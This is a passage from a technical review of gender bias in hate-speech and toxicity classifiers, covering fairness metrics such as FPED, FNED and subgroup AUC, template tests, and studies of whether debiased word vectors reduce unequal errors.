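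These scores had almost no correlation with WEAT's gender scores across the 15 sets, so a good WEAT result does not ensure that "woman" is far from swear words. The comparison did not include GN-GloVe, whose loss function has no term for closeness to swear words.

Elsafoury and colleagues also tested whether bias in word vectors affects hate-speech detection. They trained two kinds of neural network on four Twitter datasets, keeping each set of vectors frozen, and correlated five bias measures with the networks' F1 scores. Only one of the 40 correlations was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. But F1 measures how well a network finds hate speech overall, so it does not show whether the network makes more mistakes about women than about men, a question they left for later work.

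### Identity terms in the training comments

Dixon and colleagues traced the problem with "I am a gay man" to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments were toxic, which implies that more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. On such data, a classifier that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will be right more often than not. "Queer" was also more common in toxic comments (0.30%, against 0.06% overall), whereas "feminist" was equally common in toxic comments and overall.

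The size of the imbalance for gender terms depends on where the comments come from. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had crowd workers label 1.8 million comments from online forums. Overall, 8% were toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mentioned women and 15.0% of those that mentioned men. A classifier trained on these comments would have slightly more basis for associating toxicity with "man" than with "woman".

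Collections of hate speech are different because researchers often find the examples by searching for particular terms. *Gender bias detection on hate speech classification* (Nascimento, Cavalcanti and Da Costa-Abreu, 2024) lists the search terms behind Waseem and Hovy's widely used set of 16,906 tweets. The terms include "feminazi" and "WomenAgainstFeminism", and a fifth of the tweets are labelled sexist. In such a collection, words for women will occur in a large share of the abusive examples.

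Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) show in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* how much the training data alone can distort a classifier's predictions. They turned each comment into a fixed vector with a pretrained transformer and trained a simple classifier on these vectors. They selected the training comments so that a mention of a group, such as Black people, matched the toxic label 80 or 90% of the time. In the test comments, the two matched only 10% of the time. Accuracy was 85.3% on new comments selected like the training data and 48.2% on the test comments. The same transformer produced all the vectors, so the changed link between group and label caused the drop. The experiment covered race, religion, sexuality and neurodiversity but not women and men, and the correlations were much stronger than in ordinary data.

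### Labels and model design

The classifier also learns from the judgement of the people who label the comments. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compares labels across annotators and targets with different attributes. It found a marked difference by age, with younger annotators tending to underestimate hate and older ones to overestimate it. The evidence for a gender difference was weaker. If annotators overlook insults aimed at women, the classifier learns to miss them too. Error rates may not reveal this, because researchers usually measure them against labels from the same kind of annotators.

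Some designs also make it easy for one word to determine the classification. Kim's network keeps only each filter's strongest response, so a filter that responds to "woman" can affect the result regardless of the other words. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, and if the input is a list of word counts, each test involves a single word.

Changing the word vectors affects these sources of bias to different degrees:

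| Source of bias | Likely effect of debiasing the vectors |
|---|---|
| Associations in the vectors | Weakens those the method targets, if the vectors stay frozen |
| Identity terms in abusive training comments | Small, as long as "woman" and "man" have different vectors |
| Annotators' labels | None |
| A design that reacts to single words | None on the design itself |

Debiasing can still limit how far a learned bias spreads. If a classifier learns to treat "woman" as a sign of toxicity, it will also treat words with similar vectors that way. GN-GloVe moves "nurse" away from "woman", so the bias should have less effect on a harmless comment about a nurse. This would not help a comment that contains "woman" itself.

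### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier flags, and a false negative is an abusive comment that it misses. The two error rates are

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{\text{harmless comments flagged}}{\text{all harmless comments}},\qquad \mathrm{FNR}=\frac{\text{abusive comments missed}}{\text{all abusive comments}} .$$

False positives silence commenters and make it harder for others to discuss the same subject. They can also affect people who object to abuse. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, found that hate-speech detectors often mistake anger or sadness about hate speech for hate. False negatives leave abuse online, where it harms the people it targets.

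The harm also depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives high scores to any comment with the word "gay". If the site deletes high-scoring comments, the bias harms people who use the word. If moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments with the word appear sooner than others. If the site publishes all the checked comments at the same time, the bias may make no difference to the writers.

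### FPED and FNED

Dixon and colleagues summarize unequal errors with the false positive equality difference and the false negative equality difference:

$$\mathrm{FPED}=\sum_{t\in T}|\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_t|,\qquad \mathrm{FNED}=\sum_{t\in T}|\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FNR}_t| .$$

Here $T$ is the set of identity terms or groups, $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ is the false positive rate for comments that contain term $t$, and $\mathrm{FPR}$ is the rate for the whole test set. A value of zero means all the rates are equal.

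Suppose a test set has 100 harmless sentences with male terms and 100 with female terms. The classifier flags 10 of the first hundred and 30 of the second. The overall rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%, so

$$\mathrm{FPED}=|0.20-0.10|+|0.20-0.30|=0.20 .$$

The figure would be the same if the two groups were swapped, so it does not show on its own which group is worse off. It also grows with the number of terms. Nascimento and colleagues divide the sum by the number of terms, which would turn 0.20 into 0.10, but still call the result FPED. Dixon and colleagues report an FPED of 74.13 and an FNED of 36.73 for their ordinary classifier. One classifier could not reach 74, because there are about fifty terms and each adds at most 1, so these are probably totals over the ten copies they trained. Figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

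FPED and FNED are only informative alongside a measure of accuracy, because a useless classifier can get a perfect score of zero on both. If a classifier flags every comment, its false positive rate is 100% and its false negative rate is 0% for both men and women, so FPED and FNED are both zero. If it flags nothing, the rates are reversed and both measures are again zero.

The gap between groups also depends on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a comment. A site that raises its threshold may change the gap without changing the classifier.

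### Measures that need no threshold

Borkan and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by using the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 if the classifier ranks every pair correctly and 0.5 if it does no better than guessing.

They divide the test comments into a subgroup $g$, such as comments that mention women, and the background, which is everything else. With $D^+$ for abusive and $D^-$ for harmless background comments, and $D_g^+$ and $D_g^-$ for those in the subgroup, the three measures are

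$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Subgroup AUC}&=\mathrm{AUC}(D_g^-+D_g^+),\\
\text{BPSN AUC}&=\mathrm{AUC}(D^++D_g^-),\\
\text{BNSP AUC}&=\mathrm{AUC}(D^-+D_g^+).
\end{aligned}$$

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means abusive. A low value means harmless comments about the group score higher than abusive comments about others, so false positives are likely. BNSP is the reverse, so a low value means the classifier is likely to miss abuse that mentions the group.

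Take eight made-up comments with these scores:

| Comments | Harmless | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Mention women | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Others | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.8 |

Among the comments that mention women, both abusive ones score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. BNSP is also 1. For BPSN, we compare the abusive comments about others (0.5 and 0.8) with the harmless ones about women (0.3 and 0.6). The abusive comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so BPSN is 0.75. No single threshold separates all the abusive comments from all the harmless ones, because a threshold low enough to catch the abusive comment at 0.5 also flags the harmless comment about women at 0.6.

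A smaller shift in scores can leave all three AUCs near 1. Borkan and colleagues therefore add the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same label:

$$\text{Positive AEG}=\tfrac12-P(\text{background score}>\text{subgroup score}),$$

where both comments are abusive. In the example, the background comment has the higher score in one of four pairs, so the gap is $0.5-0.25=0.25$. A positive value means that the classifier gives the subgroup higher scores. There is a matching gap for harmless comments.

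These measures replaced an earlier one, pinned AUC, which *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) still lists beside them. Pinned AUC compares a group's comments with a sample of all comments, but the result also changes with the share of abusive comments in each group. The newer measures can hide problems too if researchers average them over all identity terms, as *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) does, because high scores for most terms may mask a low score for one, such as "woman".

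### Template sentences and real posts

To compare groups fairly, researchers often write templates such as "I am a ___" or "I hate all ___" and fill the gap with different identity terms. Dixon and colleagues made 77,000 sentences this way, half of them toxic. The template makes the label clear, and only the identity term changes. Real posts about men and women also differ in subject and style, as Jin and colleagues point out, so unequal errors on them may have causes other than the identity term.

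However, the results can depend heavily on how the test sentences are worded. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) wrote 43 variations of five toxicity templates, keeping nearly the same meaning but making changes such as "is a" to "can be described as a". They tested a transformer trained on Wikipedia comments across many social groups. With the new wording, FPED fell from 7.69 to 5.78 and FNED rose from 1.22 to 2.77. One template supplied 72,000 of the 75,700 original sentences, so its wording largely determined the overall result. They also examined gender alone in a sentiment classifier, where 13 of 40 rewordings changed whether the classifier was found to favour men, women or neither.

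Using many templates should help. Jin and colleagues used 333, filled each with the same seven target groups, and compared each score with the median for its template. Every detector they tested gave lower hate scores to sentences about women and disabled people, and higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims. The detectors included Perspective, a Google service for scoring comments, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. Men were not among the seven groups, so the researchers compared women with other targets of hate, not with men.

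The next test used more natural sentences written by a language model. Perspective detected 95% of the hateful sentences about gay people but only 62% of those about women. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 detected 99% and 83%, respectively. Subtracting the bias measured on the templates from Perspective's scores raised its detection rate for women to 78%, which is good evidence that the template results were not due only to the wording.

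These detectors miss hate aimed at women, while some earlier classifiers flagged harmless comments about women. Jin and colleagues mention one that labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist. Different training data could produce both errors, so a debiasing method that lowered the scores of comments with female terms would make the newer detectors miss more hate aimed at women.

Testing on real comments can reveal problems that templates miss. Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of Perspective on template sentences and found a BPSN of 0.43 for "homosexual" and 0.57 for "gay", but 1.0 for "male" and "female". On real comments, the scores were generally lower and varied more between groups. Crowd workers marked which groups each comment mentioned, so the test also covered phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity terms would miss.

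### Six ways of representing words

Nascimento and colleagues tested whether the way a classifier represents words affects its gender bias. They compared plain word counts, counts that give less weight to words found in many texts (TF-IDF), GloVe vectors trained on Twitter, fastText vectors, and features from two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa. They combined each representation with six standard classifiers and three Twitter datasets. The test set had 10,728 template sentences with 24 gendered terms, such as "wife" and "husband".

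The table gives the results for one of the classifiers, logistic regression, trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. FPED and FNED are averages over the 24 terms, and the last column is the AUC on ordinary tweets from the same collection.

| Features | FPED | FNED | Subgroup AUC | AUC on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word counts | 0.092 | 0.084 | 0.497 | 0.901 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.184 | 0.193 | 0.505 | 0.899 |
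| GloVe | 0.251 | 0.250 | 0.498 | 0.862 |
| fastText | 0.232 | 0.200 | 0.518 | 0.864 |
| BERT | 0.112 | 0.131 | 0.510 | 0.867 |
| RoBERTa | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.508 | 0.871 |

GloVe has the largest gaps here, but the ranking depends on the classifier. With a decision tree on the same tweets, FPED was 0.212 for plain word counts and 0.078 for GloVe. Across all six classifiers, FPED averaged about 0.14 for GloVe and 0.05 for BERT.

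The subgroup AUCs make these comparisons much less informative. They are all close to 0.5, and the highest in the study was 0.572, so the classifiers could hardly tell hateful template sentences from harmless ones, although they did well on ordinary tweets. BERT's gaps may be small partly because it was equally bad for every term. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, is an extreme case. With either kind of word count, its FPED and FNED were 0.000 on all three datasets, and its subgroup AUC was between 0.500 and 0.508.

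Text preprocessing may also have put GloVe at a disadvantage. Nascimento and colleagues reduced words to their stems, which turned "female" into "femal", and GloVe may have a poor vector for that stem or none. They did not test debiased vectors, so the study shows that the choice of features can matter, but not whether GN-GloVe would reduce the gaps.

### Gender-neutral test sentences

Most of these tests compare only male and female terms. Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, added neutral ones such as "sibling", "spouse" and "they", with 1,002 template sentences for each of the three groups. They also rewrote some of the training tweets in gender-neutral language. Their classifier was a neural network that reads each sentence in both directions and uses word2vec vectors without debiasing. Trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, it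 gave these results:

| Terms | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Male | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Neutral | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The classifier tended to flag harmless sentences about women and to miss abusive sentences with male or neutral terms. On a larger set of about 100,000 abusive and ordinary tweets, every AUC was at least 0.96, so the training data again made a large difference.

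Sobhani and colleagues suggest that the word vectors may explain why neutral terms behaved like male ones. "Child", "parent" and "spouse" lean towards "he" in word2vec, though "they" and "kid" lean slightly towards "she". A simpler explanation is that the sexist tweets in the training data mostly mention women, so any other term looks less toxic. Repeating the test with debiased vectors would help decide between these explanations. The test also does not measure how the classifier treats non-binary people, since neutral terms such as "parent" and "sibling" can refer to anyone.

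### Posts about women and posts by women

All these tests group posts by the people they mention. Target bias means unequal errors on posts aimed at different groups, while author bias means unequal errors on posts written by different groups. "I hate women" targets women but gives no information about its author. A classifier could treat a woman's post about football differently because of her style or dialect, even if the post contains no gendered words. Dixon and colleagues focus on the words in a comment because information about its author is usually unavailable.

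Results for women as a whole can also hide differences between groups of women. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* that accuracy was 37% lower on posts about Black women, a group with few labelled examples in their data.

Reducing one kind of bias may increase the other. If a site flags posts with female terms more readily, it will catch more abuse aimed at women but also remove more harmless posts in which women write about their own lives. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore measure both kinds of bias when they test debiased vectors in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*.

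## Debiased vectors in hate-speech and toxicity classifiers

Most of the evidence on how debiased word vectors affect abuse detection comes from five studies, none of which uses GN-GloVe. They apply hard debiasing, a variant of it, or soft debiasing to word2vec, fastText and GloVe vectors. Researchers did use GN-GloVe in a smaller study on detecting sexist remarks at work, a closely related task, but they measured only accuracy.

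### Accuracy before and after debiasing

For *Automatic Detection of Sexist Statements Commonly Used at the Workplace*, Grosz and Conde-Cespedes (2020) collected about 1,100 statements that someone might make at work. Just over half came from Waseem and Hovy's tweet dataset, and the rest from work-related quotations, the press, and students and faculty. Grosz and Conde-Cespedes labelled 55% of the statements as sexist, for example "Women always get more upset than men."

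Their main classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions and carries information along as it goes. A second version added attention, which lets the network give some words more weight than others. These are the F1 scores with three kinds of starting vectors:

| Starting vectors | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.76 |
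| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Without attention, precision and recall were also the same for GloVe and GN-GloVe. With attention, GN-GloVe scored 0.01 lower, a difference of about two statements if the test set held a tenth of the data. Grosz and Conde-Cespedes suggest that gender associations either give the classifier a slight advantage or are irrelevant to the task, but the difference is too small to show which explanation is right.

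They did not compare errors on statements about women with errors on statements about men. Their best classifier, which used plain GloVe, tended to label statements containing "women and men" as sexist, and it would be useful to know whether GN-GloVe made this less common. They also don't say whether they kept the gender coordinate. Many of the original tweets attacked a television contestant called Kat, and the researchers often replaced her name with "she" or "her", which may even have strengthened the link between women and sexism.

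Şahinuç, Yilmaz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of gender bias on hate speech detection*, used a much larger dataset of 20,000 English and 20,000 Turkish tweets about gender, which annotators had labelled hateful, offensive or normal. They applied hard debiasing to fastText vectors, averaged the word vectors in each tweet and passed the average to a simple classifier. Turkish pronouns have no gender, so the researchers took the Turkish gender direction from *kadın* ("woman") and *adam* ("man").

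They also tested BERT, a transformer, which they debiased differently, by training it further on sentences with ambiguous pronouns in which they had swapped the male and female words. As a control, they trained another copy of BERT on the original sentences, so that extra training alone could not explain a difference between the two copies. They did not run this test in Turkish because the method relies on gendered pronouns, which Turkish lacks.

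| Model | F1 before debiasing | F1 after debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| fastText, English | 0.712 | 0.709 |
| fastText, Turkish | 0.655 | 0.663 |
| BERT, English | 0.797 | 0.807 |

Each figure is an average over ten test sets of 2,000 tweets. The share of tweets labeled correctly went from 71.8% to 71.7% for English fastText, about two tweets per test set, and from 66.3% to 67.3% for Turkish, about 20 tweets. Şahinuç and colleagues report no significance tests for these changes. Changing the classifier had a larger effect in English, where a support vector machine on weighted word counts reached 0.753, well above fastText with either set of vectors. In Turkish it reached 0.663, the same as debiased fastText.

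Şahinuç and colleagues conclude that removing gender bias can improve hate-speech detection. The BERT result gives this some support, but for static vectors they found one small gain and one even smaller loss. They also examined some errors that debiasing corrected. For example, the ordinary Turkish classifier labelled a report about preparations for a feminist women's strike as hate speech, but the debiased one labelled it as normal. They think equalizing may have moved words such as "feminist" away from hateful words. A fairness test would have to count such errors, and any new ones that debiasing caused, separately for tweets about women and tweets about men.

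### Template sentences about women and men

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, measured the gap between the genders directly. They trained classifiers on about 18,000 tweets, a third of which were sexist, from Waseem and Hovy's collection and a follow-up to it. They tested the classifiers on 576 pairs of template sentences. The sentences in each pair differed only in a gendered term, such as "man" or "woman", and the templates combined these terms with both offensive and harmless words.

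They used three networks. The first was a convolutional network with the same filter sizes as Kim's. The second was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads the words in order and keeps a running summary. The third was a GRU that reads in both directions and has attention. They repeated every experiment ten times and averaged the results.

Because half of the sentences have male terms and half have female ones, the overall false positive rate lies midway between the rates for the two groups. FPED, which adds up each group's distance from the overall rate, therefore equals the difference between the two groups' rates. With ordinary word2vec vectors, the convolutional network had an FPED of 0.263, so its false positive rates for sentences with female and male terms differed by about 26 percentage points. In all experiments, the classifiers were biased towards treating female terms as signs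 of sexism.

Park and colleagues then replaced the word2vec vectors with the hard-debiased ones that Bolukbasi and colleagues had published. They also tried gender swapping, which adds copies of the training tweets with male and female words exchanged.

| Classifier | Change | FPED | FNED | AUC on templates | AUC on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | None | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.635 | 0.906 |
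| | Debiased vectors | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.627 | 0.902 |
| | Gender swapping | 0.104 | 0.164 | 0.676 | 0.898 |
| | Both | 0.096 | 0.157 | 0.647 | 0.895 |
| GRU | None | 0.254 | 0.301 | 0.633 | 0.887 |
| | Debiased vectors | 0.270 | 0.274 | 0.658 | 0.882 |
| | Gender swapping | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.657 | 0.879 |
| | Both | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.667 | 0.873 |
| GRU with attention | None | 0.306 | 0.315 | 0.631 | 0.890 |
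| | Debiased vectors | 0.330 | 0.291 | 0.656 | 0.885 |
| | Gender swapping | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.667 | 0.879 |
| | Both | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.689 | 0.877 |

On their own, the debiased vectors increased FPED in all three networks. FNED, the gap in missed abuse, rose in the convolutional network and fell slightly in the two GRUs. Park and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, so the GRUs' FPED increases of 0.016 and 0.024 may be noise, but no network treated harmless sentences about women and men more equally after debiasing.

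Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that debiased vectors alone would solve most of the problem. It lists them as one of three methods that "can effectively reduce gender bias by 90-98%". The 98% is the fall in FNED when the GRU had both debiased vectors and gender swapping, and FPED fell by 89% in the same experiment. Gender swapping alone reduced the two gaps by 85% and 84%, while the vectors alone reduced FNED by 9% and increased FPED by 6%.

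The debiased vectors did seem to help when combined with gender swapping, lowering both gaps in all three networks, though only slightly in the convolutional one. A likely reason is that gender swapping gives each tweet about a woman a copy about a man with the same label, so the training data no longer link one gender to sexism. The remaining differences would then come largely from the vectors, and equalizing makes the vectors of paired words more symmetrical. Without gender swapping, the training data still link "woman" to sexism, and debiased vectors leave the word distinct enough for the classifier to learn that link. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

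Their experiments with random starting vectors also suggest that the tweets are the main source of bias. Random vectors contain no gender associations from news text or Wikipedia, yet the convolutional network had an FPED of 0.249 with them, nearly as high as the 0.263 with word2vec. FPED was lower with random vectors for the GRU (0.136 against 0.254) and the GRU with attention (0.219 against 0.306), so the pretrained vectors may contribute to the bias in these two networks. But the GRU with random vectors had an AUC of only 0.536 on the templates, barely better than guessing, so its low FPED may reflect poor classification rather than less bias.

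Changing the training data made a much larger difference. Park and colleagues trained the same networks on 60,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled for abuse in general. With word2vec vectors, FPED was between 0.021 and 0.037, FNED was at most 0.017, and the AUC on the templates was at least 0.997. They attribute these results to the dataset's size, class balance and systematic collection.

The labels probably also matter. The templates contain general insults such as "disgusting" and "idiotic", which a classifier trained on general abuse should recognize. A classifier trained only on sexism is less likely to flag "You are a disgusting man", which may be why the AUC on the templates stayed below 0.7 for every network trained on the sexist tweets alone. Near-perfect classification also limits the gap between groups, because the error rates of two equally sized groups can differ by at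 most twice the overall rate. Park and colleagues did not try debiased vectors on this second dataset, where there was already hardly any gap.

### A result in the other direction

In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) got a much better result from debiased vectors on nearly the same task. They used the 12,097 tweets from the sexism dataset that they could still collect, generated template sentences as Park and colleagues did, and trained an LSTM ten times for each setting.

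| Vectors | Gender swapping | FPED | FNED | AUC on templates | AUC on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | No | 0.147 | 0.204 | 0.673 | 0.920 |
| Debiased | No | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.624 | 0.900 |
| GloVe | Yes | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.651 | 0.911 |
| Debiased | Yes | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.611 | 0.890 |

Here the debiased vectors alone cut FPED by two-thirds, about as much as gender swapping did, and halved FNED. This is the most favourable published result for debiased static vectors in abuse detection.

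The main difficulty is that the two sets of vectors may differ in more than debiasing. The ordinary vectors are GloVe, but for the debiased ones Zhang and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose published vectors are word2vec trained on Google News. If Zhang and colleagues used those, their comparison combines the effect of debiasing with the effect of switching from GloVe to word2vec. In a cleaner test, Park and colleagues compared debiased word2vec with ordinary word2vec and found no such improvement.

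The classifier with debiased vectors was also worse at telling offensive sentences from harmless ones, as its AUC on the templates fell from 0.673 to 0.624. Zhang and colleagues warn that a classifier can lower FPED and FNED by making trivial predictions, and they included the AUC to detect this. Some of the improvement in the gaps could come from a general loss of sensitivity, though a fall of 0.049 doesn't mean that the predictions had become trivial. They report significance tests for other comparisons, such as gender swapping against no swapping, but not for debiased vectors against GloVe.

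In both studies, however, the smallest gaps came from experiments that changed the training as well as the vectors. Zhang and colleagues also reweighted the training tweets instead of swapping genders, and with debiased vectors this lowered FPED to 0.007.

### Comments from online forums

Cheng and colleagues tested debiased vectors on real comments from the forum data that Borkan and colleagues had used. They trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences from Reddit, debiased the vectors in five ways and used each set in an LSTM that classifies comments as toxic or not. Their own method, JoSEC, tries to remove gender, racial and religious bias together.

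JoSEC first finds several bias directions for each category, in much the same way as hard debiasing finds the gender direction. Together, the directions for one category span a subspace. It then looks for the single direction $u$, of length 1, that lies closest to all the subspaces, by making the following sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(u\cdot v_{ik})^2 .$$

Here $v_{ik}$ is the $k$-th direction for category $i$, $K$ is the number of directions per category and $N$ is the number of categories. The method then removes $u$ from the vectors with standard hard debiasing. The other four methods also use hard debiasing but choose the directions differently. One handles the three categories in sequence, another uses word lists for groups such as African American women, and two add or average the subspaces.

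With ordinary vectors, FPED and FNED for gender added up to 1.27. The table shows the changes after debiasing, where a negative number means a smaller gap. The last column gives the mean average cosine (MAC), a score for the vectors alone. A higher MAC means a weaker association between group words and stereotypes. The MAC was 0.623 before debiasing.

| Method | FPED | FNED | Total | MAC for gender |
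|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category after another | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.04 | about 0.66 |
| Word lists for combined groups | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 | – |
| Sum of subspaces | −0.03 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.598 |
| Mean of subspaces | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.657 |
| JoSEC | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.703 |

The best methods reduced the total by 0.05, or about 4%. In three of the five cases one gap shrank while the other grew, so missed toxicity offset much of the apparent effect on false positives. Debiasing more often made the gaps for race and religion slightly worse, with changes from −0.01 to +0.04 for race and from −0.01 to +0.05 for religion. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the debiased vectors have little influence on bias in toxicity classification.

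The way Cheng and colleagues calculated the gaps may account for some of this. They compared the error rate for each group with the rate for all comments, including those that mention no gender. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of all harmless comments, but 20% of harmless comments about women and 20% of those about men. FPED is then 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, although the classifier treats women and men alike. Gender debiasing makes male and female words more symmetrical, so there is no obvious reason it would close a gap that both groups share. Cheng and colleagues do not give separate error rates for women and men, so it is unclear how much of the 1.27 comes from a shared gap. If there were only two gender groups, the average deviation would be about 0.3 per error rate, which is large enough that a shared gap seems likely.

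### Posts by women and posts about women

Sun and colleagues published the most detailed test in August 2025. They applied both hard and soft debiasing to word2vec, fastText and GloVe vectors, then used the vectors in a bidirectional GRU. They froze the vectors so that training on the posts could not change them.

The test for author bias compared false positives on 83,077 English tweets, about half by women and half by men; 37% of the tweets were hateful. The test for target bias compared false negatives on 44,671 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, 56% of which were offensive.

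They analysed the errors with logistic regression. A coefficient of zero means the odds of an error are the same for women and men, and a coefficient of 0.69 means they are twice as high for women. In the table, the rows for ordinary vectors give the difference between women and men. The rows for debiased vectors are most naturally read as the change in that difference, since the regression has an interaction between gender and debiasing. Adding the two gives the difference after debiasing, which the last column shows as the odds of missing an offensive post about women relative to one about men.

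| Vectors | False positives, posts by women | Missed posts about women | Odds of a miss, women relative to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | −0.020 | −0.423 | 0.66 |
| change with hard debiasing | +0.128 | +0.685 | 1.30 |
| change with soft debiasing | +0.008 | +0.702 | 1.32 |
| fastText | −0.075 | +0.256 | 1.29 |
| change with hard debiasing | +0.051 | +0.419 | 1.96 |
| change with soft debiasing | +0.248 | −0.105 | 1.16 |
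| GloVe | +0.046 | +0.540 | 1.72 |
| change with hard debiasing | 0.000 | −0.094 | 1.56 |
| change with soft debiasing | +0.049 | −0.036 | 1.65 |

None of the changes for female authors was significant. The largest came with soft-debiased fastText, which made false positives on women's posts more likely (p = 0.07). The classifiers showed little author bias against women to begin with, so debiasing had little to correct.

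Sun and colleagues summarize their results on author bias inconsistently. They write that hard debiasing reduced false positives for women relative to men, but their table shows an increase with word2vec and fastText and no change with GloVe. They also describe hard debiasing as the more effective method against author bias, especially for race, yet conclude that debiasing cannot effectively reduce it, and for gender the table supports only this conclusion.

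For posts about women, only two changes were significant. The classifier with word2vec vectors became more likely to miss offensive posts about women, relative to posts about men, after hard debiasing (p = 0.041) and after soft debiasing (p = 0.042). Before debiasing, it had caught more of the posts about women.

These two results are weaker than they look. Both compare a debiased classifier with the same ordinary word2vec classifier. Of the nine classifiers, only that one was better at catching offence against women than against men. The other eight have odds above 1, whether their vectors are debiased or not. If the ordinary word2vec classifier did unusually well by chance, any retraining would probably have made it look worse. Sun and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, which would have settled the question. They also looked at 18 changes in target bias, including those for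 race, and chance alone would produce about one significant result.

The sample sizes are also uncertain. The paper reports 38,880 tweets targeting Black people, but the collection has only about 25,000 offensive posts. The paper's figures are probably counts of annotations, and several people may have annotated the same post. If the regression treated multiple annotations of one post as separate posts, the p-values are too low.

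It is also unclear which GloVe vectors Sun and colleagues used. They say the vectors were trained on two billion tweets, but they link to a file of vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire. The file's name indicates vectors of 300 numbers, the same length as those in the study. If they used that file, their contrast between tweet-based GloVe vectors and the other two, news-based sets does not hold, and nobody has yet tested debiased Twitter vectors in this way.

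Sun and colleagues (2025) consider their word2vec result a confirmation of Park and colleagues (2018), who also found more gender bias with debiased word2vec, but the two results concern opposite errors. Park and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged too many sentences about women, and debiasing increased that tendency. With debiased vectors, Sun and colleagues' classifier became more likely to miss offence against women. Debiased word2vec did not reliably help in either study.

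Overall accuracy changed little. On the posts about targets, the F1 score for offensive posts fell from 0.880 to 0.864 with both hard- and soft-debiased word2vec, and most other changes were about this size or smaller.

Soft debiasing can still change the scores of individual posts a great deal. Sun and colleagues list posts that the classifier labelled harmless before soft debiasing and offensive afterwards. The score of "Well that's ok-you're a girl", for example, rose from 0.16 to 0.69. They take such cases as a sign that debiasing helps a classifier detect sexist stereotypes. However, they picked the posts with the largest shifts towards "offensive" and do not show those that shifted the other way. Overall, the classifier became relatively worse at detecting offence against women with the same soft-debiased word2vec vectors.

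### Scores for the vectors and errors in the classifier

Sun and colleagues also examined whether vectors with better scores on three bias measures led to fairer classifiers. The first measure is MAC, where 1 means no association with either gender. The second, the bias analogy score, measures how closely the vectors reproduce pairings such as "male" with "doctor" and "female" with "nurse", and 0 is best. The third compares how close gendered words are to positive and to negative words, and 0 is neutral.

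The same vectors often score well on one measure and badly on another. Soft debiasing improved word2vec's MAC score for gender from 0.813 to 0.896 but worsened its analogy score from 0.147 to 0.212. Among the ordinary vectors, FastText had the worst scores on the two stereotype measures and the best on sentiment.

Of the three, only the sentiment score was significantly associated with missed offence against women. Classifiers built on vectors with more neutral scores had relatively fewer misses, and Sun and colleagues conclude that scores for vectors can predict target bias, though not author bias. The conclusion about target bias seems too strong for gender, because there were only nine sets of vectors and the clearest change in the study goes against the pattern. Soft debiasing brought the sentiment score of word2vec closer to zero, from −0.016 to 0.010, but misses of offence against women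 became more likely. GloVe fits the pattern better, since its score improved slightly and the misses became slightly less likely.

Cheng and colleagues also found no clear link between the vectors' MAC scores and the classifiers' error gaps. JoSEC had by far the best MAC score for gender and reduced the error gaps by 4%. Adding the subspaces made the MAC score worse than before debiasing, and the total gap stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues see this as consistent with the results of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who tested the link more directly.

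Sun and colleagues also report that, in both of their datasets, vectors with better MAC scores were associated with fewer false positives overall but more missed hate. They suspect that debiasing removes contextual information the classifier needs. A site that looks only at the gap between women and men could overlook this, because the gap can stay the same while the filter misses more abuse, whoever its target.

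### Debiasing for sentiment

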